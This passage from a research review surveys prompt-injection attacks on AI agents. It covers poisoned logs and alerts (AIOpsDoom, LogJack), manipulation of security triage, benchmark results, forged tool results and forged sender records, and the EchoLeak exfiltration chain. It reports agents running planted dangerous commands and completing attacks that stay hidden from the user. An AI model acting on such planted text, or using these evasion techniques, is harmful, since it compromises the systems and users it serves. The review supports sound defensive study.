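The action must come from the user or a system rule, or have the user's explicit approval (SrcOK). There must be no safe way to finish the task without it (Nec), and the organisation's permission table must allow it (Auth). Even a convincing deadline on a web page satisfies none of these conditions. With the rules in place, no attack succeeded on Codex or ZCode, and both agents completed every task.

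Those perfect scores partly reflect the design of the test. Every simulated workplace offered a safe, slower way to finish the task, so the necessity condition alone was enough to rule out every attack. Under a real deadline, there may be no such alternative, and the agent would then have to rely on the other two conditions. Nothing outside the model enforces the rules, so the agent would also have to apply them correctly.

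## Demonstrated attacks on agents that read logs and alerts

An attack through a web page works only if the agent visits the page. Agents that maintain computer systems are easier to reach, because those systems log much of what outsiders send them and the agents read the logs to find faults. Text planted in a log looks like evidence about the problem the agent is trying to solve.

### How outsiders write in a log

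When a visitor asks a website for a page that does not exist, the web server usually logs the requested address. It may also log the browser string, a short text that identifies the visitor's browser. A failed login often leaves the attempted user name in the log. The visitor's software supplies all of these values, so an attacker can replace any of them with other text. The server records them as received because an engineer tracing an error needs to see what caused it.

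Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, treat cloud telemetry as partly written by the attacker. They built an agent that investigates activity on a decoy, a storage area that no legitimate user has a reason to open. A decoy increases the agent's exposure to prompt injection, because an attacker who suspects one can choose file names for the agent to read. They propose separating the fields that the cloud provider generates from those that a client supplies, and marking the client's fields as data. Their prototype omits most of these protections, and they say nobody should deploy such a system without them.

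Some monitoring services let outsiders write a whole report. In June, The Hacker News (2026) described Tenet Security's demonstration attack on Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Sentry accepts reports from anyone who has a project's identifier, which The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes as a public credential. Sentry's connector passes the reports to coding agents as trusted output. Tenet's researchers forged an error report, and agents asked to fix the error ran the researchers' code.

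### From a false diagnosis to a harmful repair

The most complete demonstration comes from Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*. They attacked agents that investigate faults and propose repairs, a use of AI known as AIOps. Their attacker has no account on the system and does not know which model the agent uses. The attack has four stages, which they automated in a program called AIOpsDoom:

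1. The attacker finds out what software the target runs and writes a short text. It gives a false cause for a fault and a matching repair that would make the system less secure.
2. The program collects the pages and forms that accept input and sends them malformed requests, with the text in every field it can change. Some requests cause errors, and the system logs those errors with the text inside.
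3. The flood of failed requests pushes the error count past a threshold. The monitoring system raises an alert, which starts the agent.
4. The agent reads the logs, adopts the false diagnosis, and recommends or carries out the repair. The attacker then exploits the weakness.

In one run, the target was a small social network called SocialNet. The attacker's text blamed missing-page errors on outdated server software and proposed an upgrade from a source that the attacker controlled. The agent looked at metrics for four steps and read the planted text at the fifth, inside an error message about a user who did not exist. Such a message should not contain repair advice, but the agent accepted the advice. Its final report supported the false diagnosis with the exact version of the server software, a correct detail that the attacker's text had not mentioned.

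The agent's task is to find a cause and a repair, and the planted text supplies both, so the attacker does not need to command the agent to do anything. In the SocialNet run, the repair was phrased as an instruction, as repairs in technical documents usually are, but the planted text contained no instruction to abandon the task. This technique is close to what Damianakis and Psounis call task embedding.

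Pasquini and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary prompt injection. They kept the harmful repair but replaced the false diagnosis with ten standard injection openings collected online, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. None of these attacks worked, even on the combination of application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of the runs and ignored it in 42.9%. The comparison is somewhat biased against commands, because most of the openings were designed for chatbots. One introduces a novelist and another a student with a deadline tomorrow, and both would be out of place in a server log. The failure of the student opening is therefore weak evidence about how deadlines affect agents.

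### Why the detectors missed it

Pasquini and colleagues also tested the planted text on three programs that screen for prompt injection. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of it, and a research system called DataSentinel flagged 15%. None raised a false alarm on clean text. Such detectors look for text written to take over a model, whereas the planted text offers a wrong diagnosis that reads like ordinary technical advice.

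The log format may also have helped to hide the text. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted harmful commands in cloud logs and presented many of them as documented fixes. Google's detector flagged none of the 32 attack texts and Microsoft's flagged one. The detectors caught the same texts when Shah presented them without the surrounding log format, so timestamps and error codes can hide even a plain command from a detector.

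### Success rates by application and model

Pasquini and colleagues tested three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 runs. An attack counted as successful if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. Another model judged whether they matched, and a manual check of 20 runs found no mistakes. The overall success rate was 90%.

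| Factor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | SocialNet 97%, AstronomyShop 92%, HotelReservation 82% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Harmful repair | Downgrade to a vulnerable version 93%, untrusted software source 88%, weaker security settings 88% |

The gap between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02). Pasquini and colleagues suggest that the stronger model more often detects that the advice has no reason to be there.

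The differences between applications have more to do with logging. HotelReservation exposed only the web addresses of requests, and the codes that replace spaces and punctuation in those addresses garbled the attacker's text. AstronomyShop produced so much other telemetry that the agent sometimes never read a planted entry. The agents recognised only about four of the 20 failed attacks that the paper breaks down.

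During these tests, the applications had no real fault that the agent could have diagnosed instead of the planted one. The attacker's own requests caused all the unusual errors. In a real outage, the agent might find better evidence and reject the false explanation, but an attacker can avoid this by acting when the applications are working normally.

For the 90% figure, Pasquini and colleagues also assumed what they call a non-adaptive defender, an organisation that does not know about this kind of attack and has not prepared for it. They counted recommendations as successes too, although a human engineer might reject some of them. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey by Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), found that the evidence on such agents is much stronger for diagnosis than for carrying out changes.

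GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models, and somewhat newer ones varied widely in Shah's tests. In April 2026, Shah gave eight models a debugging task with permission to fix problems, and measured how often the first dangerous command they ran exactly matched the planted one. The rate was 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, 53.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 52.5% for GPT-4o, 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the instructions told the models to report their findings without fixing anything, Llama's rate fell to 30.0% and no other model exceeded 1.9%.

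Some agents run commands from logs even when nobody has planted them. Shah's control runs used harmless logs, some of which described repairs that engineers had already finished. Llama ran a dangerous command in 44% of the control runs and Opus 4.6 in 18%. Part of Llama's high rate therefore reflects a general tendency to run dangerous commands when debugging.

### Removing what outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield. Before the agent reads any text, AIOpsShield replaces everything that an outsider could have written, whether or not it is deceptive.

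Before deploying the agent, the defender runs AIOpsDoom's search on the system with a harmless marker word in place of the attacker's text. If the marker then appears in a log entry, metric or trace, outsiders can fill the field that contains it. For each loosely formatted entry, a language model writes a template, which is a search pattern that recognises similar entries and picks out the exposed field. For strictly structured data, the program derives the template directly.

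Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield checks all telemetry against these templates and replaces the content of each exposed field with a neutral label, such as a numbered user. The same content always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that forty errors involve one user name. Human engineers can read the original content.

The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. With AIOpsShield, none of the attacks succeeded. The test design contributed a lot to that result, because the same program found the exposed fields for both the defence and the attack. An adaptive attacker would look for a field that the defender's search had missed.

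Pasquini and colleagues argue that the defender has the advantage over the attacker because the defender can read the source code. This is plausible, but the defender must search the code thoroughly, and a software update could add a log message that no template covers. They acknowledge that the generated patterns may contain mistakes and recommend checking them by hand. Some telemetry may also lack the regular structure that a template needs. AIOpsShield cannot help if the attacker reaches the agent by another route, such as a malicious tool. It also does not change the error count, so an outsider can still trigger an alert and send the agent looking for a fault that does not exist.

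AIOpsShield appears to reduce the agent's performance on ordinary work only slightly, but the test was narrow. Without an attack, the agent completed 18 of 36 runs unprotected and 17 of 36 with AIOpsShield. The twelve tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a misconfigured network port and an unregistered database user. The agent failed five of the tasks every time in both conditions, so those tasks could not reveal a drop in performance. Neither fault seems to depend on what a visitor typed. If a particular search term crashed a shop's website, the agent would see a label instead of the term and might never find the cause.

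Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose a less drastic approach that keeps the text. The program that runs the agent labels each tool result with its source and stores its records where neither the agent nor an attacker can alter them. The label prevents a false diagnosis only if a later rule uses it.

### Attacks on security triage

Security teams use language models for triage, or sorting real attacks from false alarms. An attacker who targets such a model usually wants it to overlook something. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a request probing a website for weaknesses can also carry the text that plays down the probe, so the attacker needs no extra step to deliver it.

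They gave GPT-4o-mini synthetic log entries and asked for one of three outputs: a label such as "benign" or "malicious", a short summary, or advice on what to do. The model had no tools. They tested four kinds of planted text:

- a plain command to disregard earlier instructions
- forged authority, in which the text claims to come from someone senior on the security team
- fake log structure, which imitates the end of the log and then adds a verdict of its own
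- an instruction formatted to look like encoded data

They combined these with four ways of presenting the task, making 48 conditions. They call all four defences, but the first is a bare prompt with no protection. The second puts tags around each field and tells the model that the contents are untrusted. The third adds a filter that removes suspicious keywords. The fourth uses the tags without the filter and restricts the output to fixed labels or prewritten sentences. Each condition included 120 malicious entries, and the table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

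| Output and planted text | No protection | Tagged fields | Tags and keyword filter | Tags and fixed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, forged authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, fake log structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, forged authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, fake log structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Advice, forged authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
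| Advice, fake log structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average of all twelve combinations | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Plain commands changed no labels and affected at most 15% of summaries and 9% of advice. The encoded-looking text failed in every case. These zero rates also serve as a baseline, showing that GPT-4o-mini rarely mislabels these entries on its own.

The averages understate the risk in all four setups because they include the two kinds of text that mostly failed, and a competent attacker would use forged authority or fake log structure instead. For those two alone, the average success rate falls from about 50% without protection to about 24% with fixed outputs.

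More protection did not always help. Forged authority changed 15% of labels when the fields were tagged, but 33% when the output was also restricted, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a binary choice pushes the model towards "benign" when it gives weight to the forged authority. But the format they describe also allowed a third label, "suspicious", so the cause is unclear.

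They also built a simulated analyst based on published results, mostly from older models. It predicted that plain commands would change 92% of labels without protection, but such commands changed none on GPT-4o-mini. This study and the one by Pasquini and colleagues both suggest that text that fits the agent's work is now more dangerous than a plain command.

### Why summaries fail more often than labels

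A model that labels a log entry makes one judgement, and an attack succeeds only if the model calls a malicious entry benign. To write a summary, the model must also decide which evidence matters, what to leave out and how much doubt to express. Planted text can influence any of these decisions.

Asking a model to summarise a log may also help the attacker, because a planted verdict that looks like the log's conclusion is an obvious sentence to repeat. A model that repeats it has summarised the text accurately but has wrongly treated the attacker's sentence as part of the record.

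Some of the gap comes from how Pandey and Bhujang scored summaries. A summary failed if it accepted the planted instruction, omitted the attack or ended with a benign verdict. With fake log structure and no protection, 96% of summaries failed by that standard, although none counted as giving an explicit benign label. The zero count is probably too low, since their own example of a successful attack is a summary stating that the entry "has been classified as benign". A fairer comparison would score labels and summaries by whether a human analyst reading them would still investigate.

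The practical risk remains even if the gap is smaller than it looks. A program that checks summaries only for the word "benign" would miss any that omit the attack. Making the model choose from fixed sentences does not solve the problem either, because a misled model can pick the reassuring one.

These results all come from one small model and synthetic logs. Real logs cut off long fields and alter punctuation, which could corrupt the planted text, as encoding did in HotelReservation.

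### What an alert contributes

Neither study tests the effect of urgency separately. Pandey and Bhujang's example used forged authority without a deadline, yet it worked on the same model that Rashidi tested with authority and urgency combined. In the experiments by Pasquini and colleagues, the alert contained none of the attacker's text and reported only that the system had logged more than 100 errors within a minute.

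That alert still helped the attacker, because it both started the agent while the planted entries were recent and determined what the agent would investigate. An agent that has to explain a rise in errors will read the error logs, which contain the attacker's planted explanation. The alert takes the place of a user's request, so the agent has little reason to check whether it should act at all. The alert also appears at the start of the context, where attacks worked best in Wen and colleagues' tests.

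An alert is convenient for the attacker but not essential. In a small test by Pasquini and colleagues, the agent instead inspected the system on a schedule and looked for anything unusual. The attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs (73%), compared with 82% for the same agent and model when an alert started the work. Chance could easily explain that difference. The attacker had again filled the logs with errors, so the agent still found something to investigate.

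Urgent wording could matter more where agents start from support tickets, because an outsider who can file a ticket writes the text the agent starts from and can put a deadline in it. Pasquini and colleagues describe this as the ideal situation for an attacker but did not test it.

Urgency can also help or hinder an attacker depending on their goal. It can hurry an agent into a harmful repair, but an attacker who wants an alert dismissed needs the agent to see nothing to worry about. Canale (2026) studied the second case in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, using language models, including Gemini 4, to triage alerts in a simulated company. The models dismissed 90% of the false alarms they saw, but also 31–44% of the real attacks. They dismissed more attacks when the attacker had written an innocent cover story into the logs.

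Canale limited the damage by sending the highest-risk alerts straight to human analysts. With that rule, an attacker who adapted the cover stories failed to get any of seven targeted attacks dismissed. That is a small sample, and in a later set of simulations the model dismissed four real attacks. Urgent wording in those logs might have worked against the attacker by drawing attention to the alert.

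A proper test of urgent alert wording would keep the incident the same and vary urgency and authority separately, with and without a suggested repair planted in the logs. In some runs, the urgent sentence should move from the alert to a log entry that the agent reads later, to separate the effect of the wording from that of its position. Some of the deadlines should be real, to catch agents that ignore genuine emergencies. The experimenter would record how often the attack succeeds and how many checks the agent makes before it acts.

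A test of urgent wording also needs a calm version of the attack that fails fairly often. If the calm version already succeeds 90% of the time, urgency can add at most ten percentage points. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, which could supply realistic material for such a test. It replays 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack through a live monitoring system that the agent has to query.

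No published study appears to have run such a test. The closest is *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026), which planted text in the alerts, tickets and logs of a simulated computer network. On three small open models, openly malicious commands led to an unsafe action in 67.5% of cases, and more plausible texts did so in 97.5%. The plausible texts included fake emergencies, fake approvals, fake updates to repair manuals and false claims of authority from vendors. Shayoni and colleagues labelled each scenario by type of attack but reported only one combined rate for the plausible texts. Some of the openly malicious commands also demanded immediate action, so urgent wording appears on both sides of the comparison.

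## Benchmarks of how often injected instructions succeed

A benchmark runs an agent through many tasks with attacks planted in them and counts how often the attacks work. Companies cite the success rates as evidence that their models are safe, and researchers use them to compare attacks. On the newest models, the rates for well-known attacks have fallen close to zero, but less familiar attacks still succeed often. The main benchmarks don't test the effect of urgent wording separately from other features of an attack.

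### How AgentDojo works

The usual design goes back to *AgentDojo* (2024). Each case pairs a user task, such as adding up last month's spending, with an injected goal, such as changing the account's password. The benchmark puts the attacker's text where the agent is likely to read it, for example in the description of a bank transaction. The agent then works in a simulated bank, using tools that change the simulated accounts. When it stops, a scoring program checks the accounts and the agent's tool calls to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The benchmark separately checks whether the user's task was completed, and it measures the agent's utility by running the same tasks without an attack.

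The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a later version with 949 pairs, 560 of them from office work, so office work makes up 59% of an average over all pairs. Han and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often in banking than in office work, so a different mix of tasks could change a model's overall attack success rate even if the model stayed the same.

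The AgentDojo paper describes its own attacks as relatively simple. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) instead searched automatically for effective attack texts on 80 AgentDojo pairs. One search method, GCG, needs access to the model's internals. The other, TAP, has a second language model rewrite the attack based on the target's responses. Both methods adapt the attack to the target model, whereas AgentDojo's standard message changes only in details such as names from one model to another.

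### Is the standard message urgent?

Lee and colleagues describe AgentDojo's standard message as an urgent note from the user. They compared it with a plain instruction and with a fake system notice on all 949 pairs, running each pair once per model. They also tested the plain instruction with added text telling the agent to handle the attacker's request first and then return to the user's task.

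| Model | Plain instruction | Fake system notice | Standard message | Plain instruction with added ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.1% | 3.0% | 37.6% | 22.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 22.0% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.5% | 4.0% | 19.6% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.7% | 3.0% | 41.8% | 25.3% |

The standard message succeeded more often than the plain instruction, by 16 to 39 percentage points, but urgency may not be the reason. The message is also written as if it came from the user, and it puts the attacker's request ahead of the real task. Telling the agent what order to work in alone produced more than half of the gain on every model, and most of it on GPT-4o-mini. This fits the explanation that agents comply when a request seems to stand between them and the user's goal. The rest of the gain could come from the false identity, the urgency or both.

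### Attacks that the user never notices

An attack success rate treats two very different outcomes as equal. In one, the agent changes the password and tells the user so, which gives the user a chance to change it back. In the other, it changes the password and reports only the month's spending. Lee and colleagues call the first outcome overt and the second covert, and split the attack success rate accordingly:

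ASR = covert success rate + overt success rate.

GPT-4o judged whether each final answer revealed the attack, and the researchers checked its judgements against another model and human labels.

The order of the agent's work helped explain the difference. In 71% of overt successes, the agent stopped right after the attacker's task, while in 68% of covert successes it returned to the user's task before stopping. An agent's final answer tends to describe the last thing it did, so returning to the user's task can hide the attack even if the agent doesn't intend to hide it.

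Lee and colleagues then built an attack to produce this sequence. The injected text is written as a follow-up request from the user and includes the ordering text. The share of successful attacks that stayed hidden can be calculated from their published rates.

| Model | Standard message: succeeded | Standard message: share hidden | Covert attack: succeeded | Covert attack: share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
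| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 79% | 55.4% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22.0% | 54% | 32.5% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6% | 50% | 38.5% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8% | 83% | 47.8% | 80% |

The new attack produced more hidden successes than the standard message on all four models. On three of them, this was only because it succeeded more often overall, as the share of its successes that stayed hidden was slightly or clearly smaller than the standard message's. The ordering text made the biggest difference to an older attack that forges conversation turns. On Llama, it raised the hidden share of that attack's successes from 8% to 70%.

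None of these texts changed in response to the model's replies, and all four models are fairly old. The covert attack, which relies on the user's identity and the order of work, succeeded more often than the message that Lee and colleagues describe as urgent.

### Product reviews that give orders

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced StakeBench, a benchmark that tests shopping agents in a working copy of an online shop. Thirteen of its 22 attack templates are indirect injections placed in product reviews, where the attacker cannot add pop-ups or change the page's structure. The other nine put the attack in the user's request. The researchers applied each template to 12 product categories, which gave 264 cases. Two browsing agents, NanoBrowser and Browser Use, each ran every case three times with GPT-5 and three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash, for 3,168 runs in total.

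Indirect attacks succeeded in 41.7% to 68.6% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the rate by 27 percentage points on NanoBrowser and by less than one point on Browser Use, so a rate measured with one agent may not apply to another that uses the same model. Attacks meant to harm the user, for instance by disclosing an address or buying the wrong product, succeeded about half the time. They disrupted the user's task in only about 19% of runs, so checking whether the agent finished the task would miss many of them.

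Several of the templates convey urgency. One is a fake alert about a failing shipping system, and another is a claim that a product batch is contaminated and needs an emergency recall. Wang and colleagues did not test calm versions of these. They refined the templates on two other models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, before testing began, and then kept them fixed.

Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker's goal resembled the user's. When a review promoted a rival product of the kind the user wanted, the agents bought it in 71% of runs on Browser Use and 79% on NanoBrowser. When the rival product came from another category, the rates fell to 31% and 28%. Results on AgentBait, the test of lures on web pages, showed a similar pattern.

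In another experiment, the researchers paired a review that urged cancellation with either a matching low rating or a contradictory high one. The high rating cut the attack's success rate against GPT-5 from 55.6% to 19.4%, but the rate against Gemini was 86.1% in both conditions. GPT-5's lower rate offers little lasting protection, because an attacker who writes the review can also choose a matching rating.

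Some of StakeBench's successful injections are debatable. In some tasks, the user authorises the agent to buy a substitute if the reviews recommend one. An agent that does so after reading a dishonest review has acted on a false claim, but it has arguably followed the user's instructions. The case would then fall outside He and colleagues' definition of injection.

### Forged data in place of commands

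Besides the forged email sender described earlier, Choi and colleagues demonstrated three other kinds of agent data injection on commercial and open-source agents.

The first attack forges an element identifier. A browsing agent's page-reading tool turns the page into a text list and numbers each button or passage. The model chooses what to click by number, and the program uses a private map to match that number to the real element. An attacker writes a product review that imitates a list entry for a button that shows more reviews, but gives it the number of the real "Buy Now" button. An agent summarising reviews has a good reason to click it, and the program then looks up the number and buys the product.

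This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and NanoBrowser, which number elements in a predictable order, but failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which uses random identifiers. Claude in Chrome asked the user to confirm the click, but its message did not identify the element.

The second attack forges a sender on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss bugs. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to apply a fix only if one of the project's maintainers recommends it. Using the same trick as the forged email, a stranger posts one comment that looks like two. The second appears to come from a maintainer and contains a command that runs the stranger's code. The agent checks who wrote the recommendation, but it reads the forged name.

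The third attack forges a tool result. Coding agents mark each tool call and its result with special text, and the attacker imitates those markers in the description of a proposed code change. The description appears to contain a record of the agent fetching the new code and finding it harmless. The agent concludes that it has already done the review and merges the real code, which is malicious. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable to the second and third attacks. By default, each asks a person to approve commands, but the reasoning the agent displayed repeated its mistake and made the action look safe.

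The imitation does not have to be exact, because a language model infers structure where ordinary software would treat a misplaced or altered quotation mark as plain text. Choi and colleagues tested six models on 157 cases involving web pages and structured records such as emails and calendar entries. The attack succeeded 31–43% of the time in structured records. On web pages, its success rate ranged from 33% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 still accepted 39% of forged records when dollar signs replaced the quotation marks, compared with 42% for the default version. Across the six models, forged fields that did not form a complete record succeeded only 12–20% of the time.

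Choi and colleagues also added 108 of these forgeries to AgentDojo and ran them on GPT-5.2 alongside the benchmark's 935 existing command injections. The forgeries succeeded in 49.1% of cases and the commands in 0.2%. The two sets have different goals. AgentDojo's commands had also been public for over a year when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, so the gap may reflect how unfamiliar the forgeries were as well as how they work. Either way, a near-zero success rate on AgentDojo's original attacks is little evidence that a model resists forgeries.

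Defences built to spot commands did not help against the forgeries. One detector flagged 35% of the command injections but none of the forgeries. Adding random codes to field names cut the forgeries' success rate to 28.7% and barely affected utility. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false item to a list, such as an extra payment in a history the agent was totalling. A strict form of CaMeL, a defence that tracks where each piece of data came from, stopped every forgery but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

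Urgent wording has no obvious role in these attacks, because the agent is already going to click, apply the fix or merge the code.

### Figures from AI companies

AI companies publish the results of injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The figures below run to August 2026. They may not describe the companies' current products, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in September, and both companies have released more models since.

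| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browsing, no safeguards | Rate per attempt | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browsing, with safeguards | Rate per attempt | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
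| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | Average rate | 3.77% |

Gray Swan is a security firm that also runs public red-teaming competitions, in which people try to make AI models misbehave. The Decoder reported its Opus 4.5 results in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which gives injection success rates as high as 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The Decoder reported the Opus 5 results in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

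The type of agent can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reported that the attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment but often succeeded when it operated a screen. Even with safeguards, the screen attack eventually succeeded in 57.1% of cases. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models on AgentDojo to examine whether security rankings hold when the attack moves to a different surface.

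According to VentureBeat's account of the Opus 4.8 card, safeguards around the model cut the success rate of injections during browsing from 31.5% to 0.5%, and to zero when extended reasoning was off. A company can therefore report very different figures for the same model, depending on whether it includes these safeguards.

Digital Applied (2026) gives success rates for adaptive attacks on coding agents of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts at each scenario. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find attacks, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, placed in content that the agent read, succeeded about 75 times as often. The earlier card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the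 model to outside services. None of these rates separates urgent attacks from calm ones, so the fall from one model to the next cannot show whether models have become better at resisting pressure in particular.

Finding no vulnerable scenarios among 129 is a strong result for Opus 5, but it can't rule out a small weakness. If 2.3% of all similar scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no vulnerable ones. Attackers can also look for scenarios unlike those in the test. The GPT-6 Astra card similarly says of its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

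### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 1% chance per attempt and 100 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

Measured success rates are lower than the formula predicts. For Opus 4.5, a first-attempt rate of 4.7% implies 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 4.6, a first-attempt rate of 17.8% implies more than 78.6% after eight independent attempts, but the measured rate took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%.

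The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the rest. The average success rate is 1%, however many times the attacker tries each scenario. More generally, if each attempt in scenario *i* succeeds with probability pᵢ, the expected share of scenarios in which the attack succeeds within *n* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. This is never higher than 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where *p* is the average of the pᵢ. Repeating identical text also adds little if the model responds in nearly the same way each time.

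An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. But a defender who notices the early failures may block all later attempts.

The formula also doesn't give the number of victims, which is what matters in a mass attack. If an attacker sends one email to 100 people whose agents each have a 1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of victims is one, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if all the agents run the same model with similar instructions, the outcomes may be closely linked. Most such emails would then have no victims, and an occasional one would have many.

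The 2.0% reported for Opus 5 is the attack success rate after 15 attempts. If later attempts were no more effective than earlier ones, the rate for a single attempt is between about 0.13% (if the attempts were independent) and 2.0%. The 2.0% is therefore not directly comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's average of 3.77%, which also comes from a different test.

### What the rates miss

A benchmark that uses one fixed template measures resistance only to that template. With the same 949 AgentDojo pairs and the same scoring, the attack success rate against Qwen3-235B ranged from 3% to 55% depending on how Lee and colleagues wrapped the attacker's request. Training on published attacks can also lower the rate through what Ye and colleagues call attack memorization. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws on a study of 14 models to propose an adaptive method that isolates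 one variable at a time. Testing urgency this way would avoid the main weakness of the standard templates, which is that they change several features at once.

Unrealistic attack texts can make a measured success rate too low or too high. A note that interrupts a bank statement to address the AI model by name may be easier to recognise than a plausible invoice, so a benchmark full of such notes could underestimate the risk. But if a review asks readers to post their home addresses, a real shop might remove it before any agent sees it, so a benchmark that includes such reviews could overestimate the risk. StakeBench places its attacks only in reviews, which makes them more plausible than attacks that assume the attacker controls a whole page, but its simulated shop does not reproduce everything a real one might do to stop them.

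Agents can also seem safe because they often fail before they reach the injected text. In StakeBench, one attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs when Browser Use started from the shop's home page and in 97.2% when it started at the planted text. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to agents making errors before they reached the attack. They suggest treating their rates as a lower bound for more capable agents, but that holds only if those agents are no better at resisting the text once they read it.

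One remedy is to leave out the runs that failed for lack of skill. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *GhostEI-Bench*, did this for phone agents facing deceptive pop-ups, messages and other threats. They calculated

vulnerability rate = (full successes + partial successes) / (all cases − failures from lack of skill).

If an agent falls for 20 attacks out of 100 and fails another 50 cases through incompetence, excluding those 50 raises its vulnerability rate from 20% to 40%. Many of the eight agents tested had vulnerability rates between 40% and 55%. This exclusion means that agents are scored on different sets of cases. A weak agent's remaining cases may be the easy ones, so its rate is not strictly comparable with a strong agent's.

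Agents can also fail tasks for reasons other than an attack. In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) exposed computer-operating agents to nine ordinary problems, including pop-ups, lost network connections and accidental clicks. Nobody was trying to redirect the agents, but their performance still dropped substantially. Some clicked on pop-ups that weren't covering the button they needed. An agent that abandons its task after an urgent pop-up may therefore be responding to the interruption rather than the urgency.

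## Attacks observed outside the laboratory

Benchmarks measure how agents respond to attacks that researchers prepared, so they don't show whether anyone attacks agents in practice. Evidence on that comes from demonstrations on live products, scans of the web for planted text, and incidents in which an agent did real damage. Only the incidents establish harm, because criminals may never use a demonstrated attack and planted text may never have fooled an agent.

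### Demonstrations on live products

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws) was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. Researchers at the security company Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. It let an outsider extract company data by sending a single email, and the victim did not have to click on anything. In general terms, the attack had five steps:

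1. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions that read like advice to a human reader. Copilot's filter for prompt injection let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a work question. Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents.
3. The email led Copilot to pick out sensitive information from its context and add it to a web address in its answer.
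4. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The link was for an image, so the employee's browser tried to load it automatically.
5. The browser could load images only from approved addresses. The researchers used an approved Microsoft service that forwarded the request, with the data in it, to an outside server.

The attack on Microsoft's Copilot worked only because the filter, the link removal and the restriction on images all failed. It did not need urgent wording, and Damianakis and Psounis cite it as an example of a calmly worded attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

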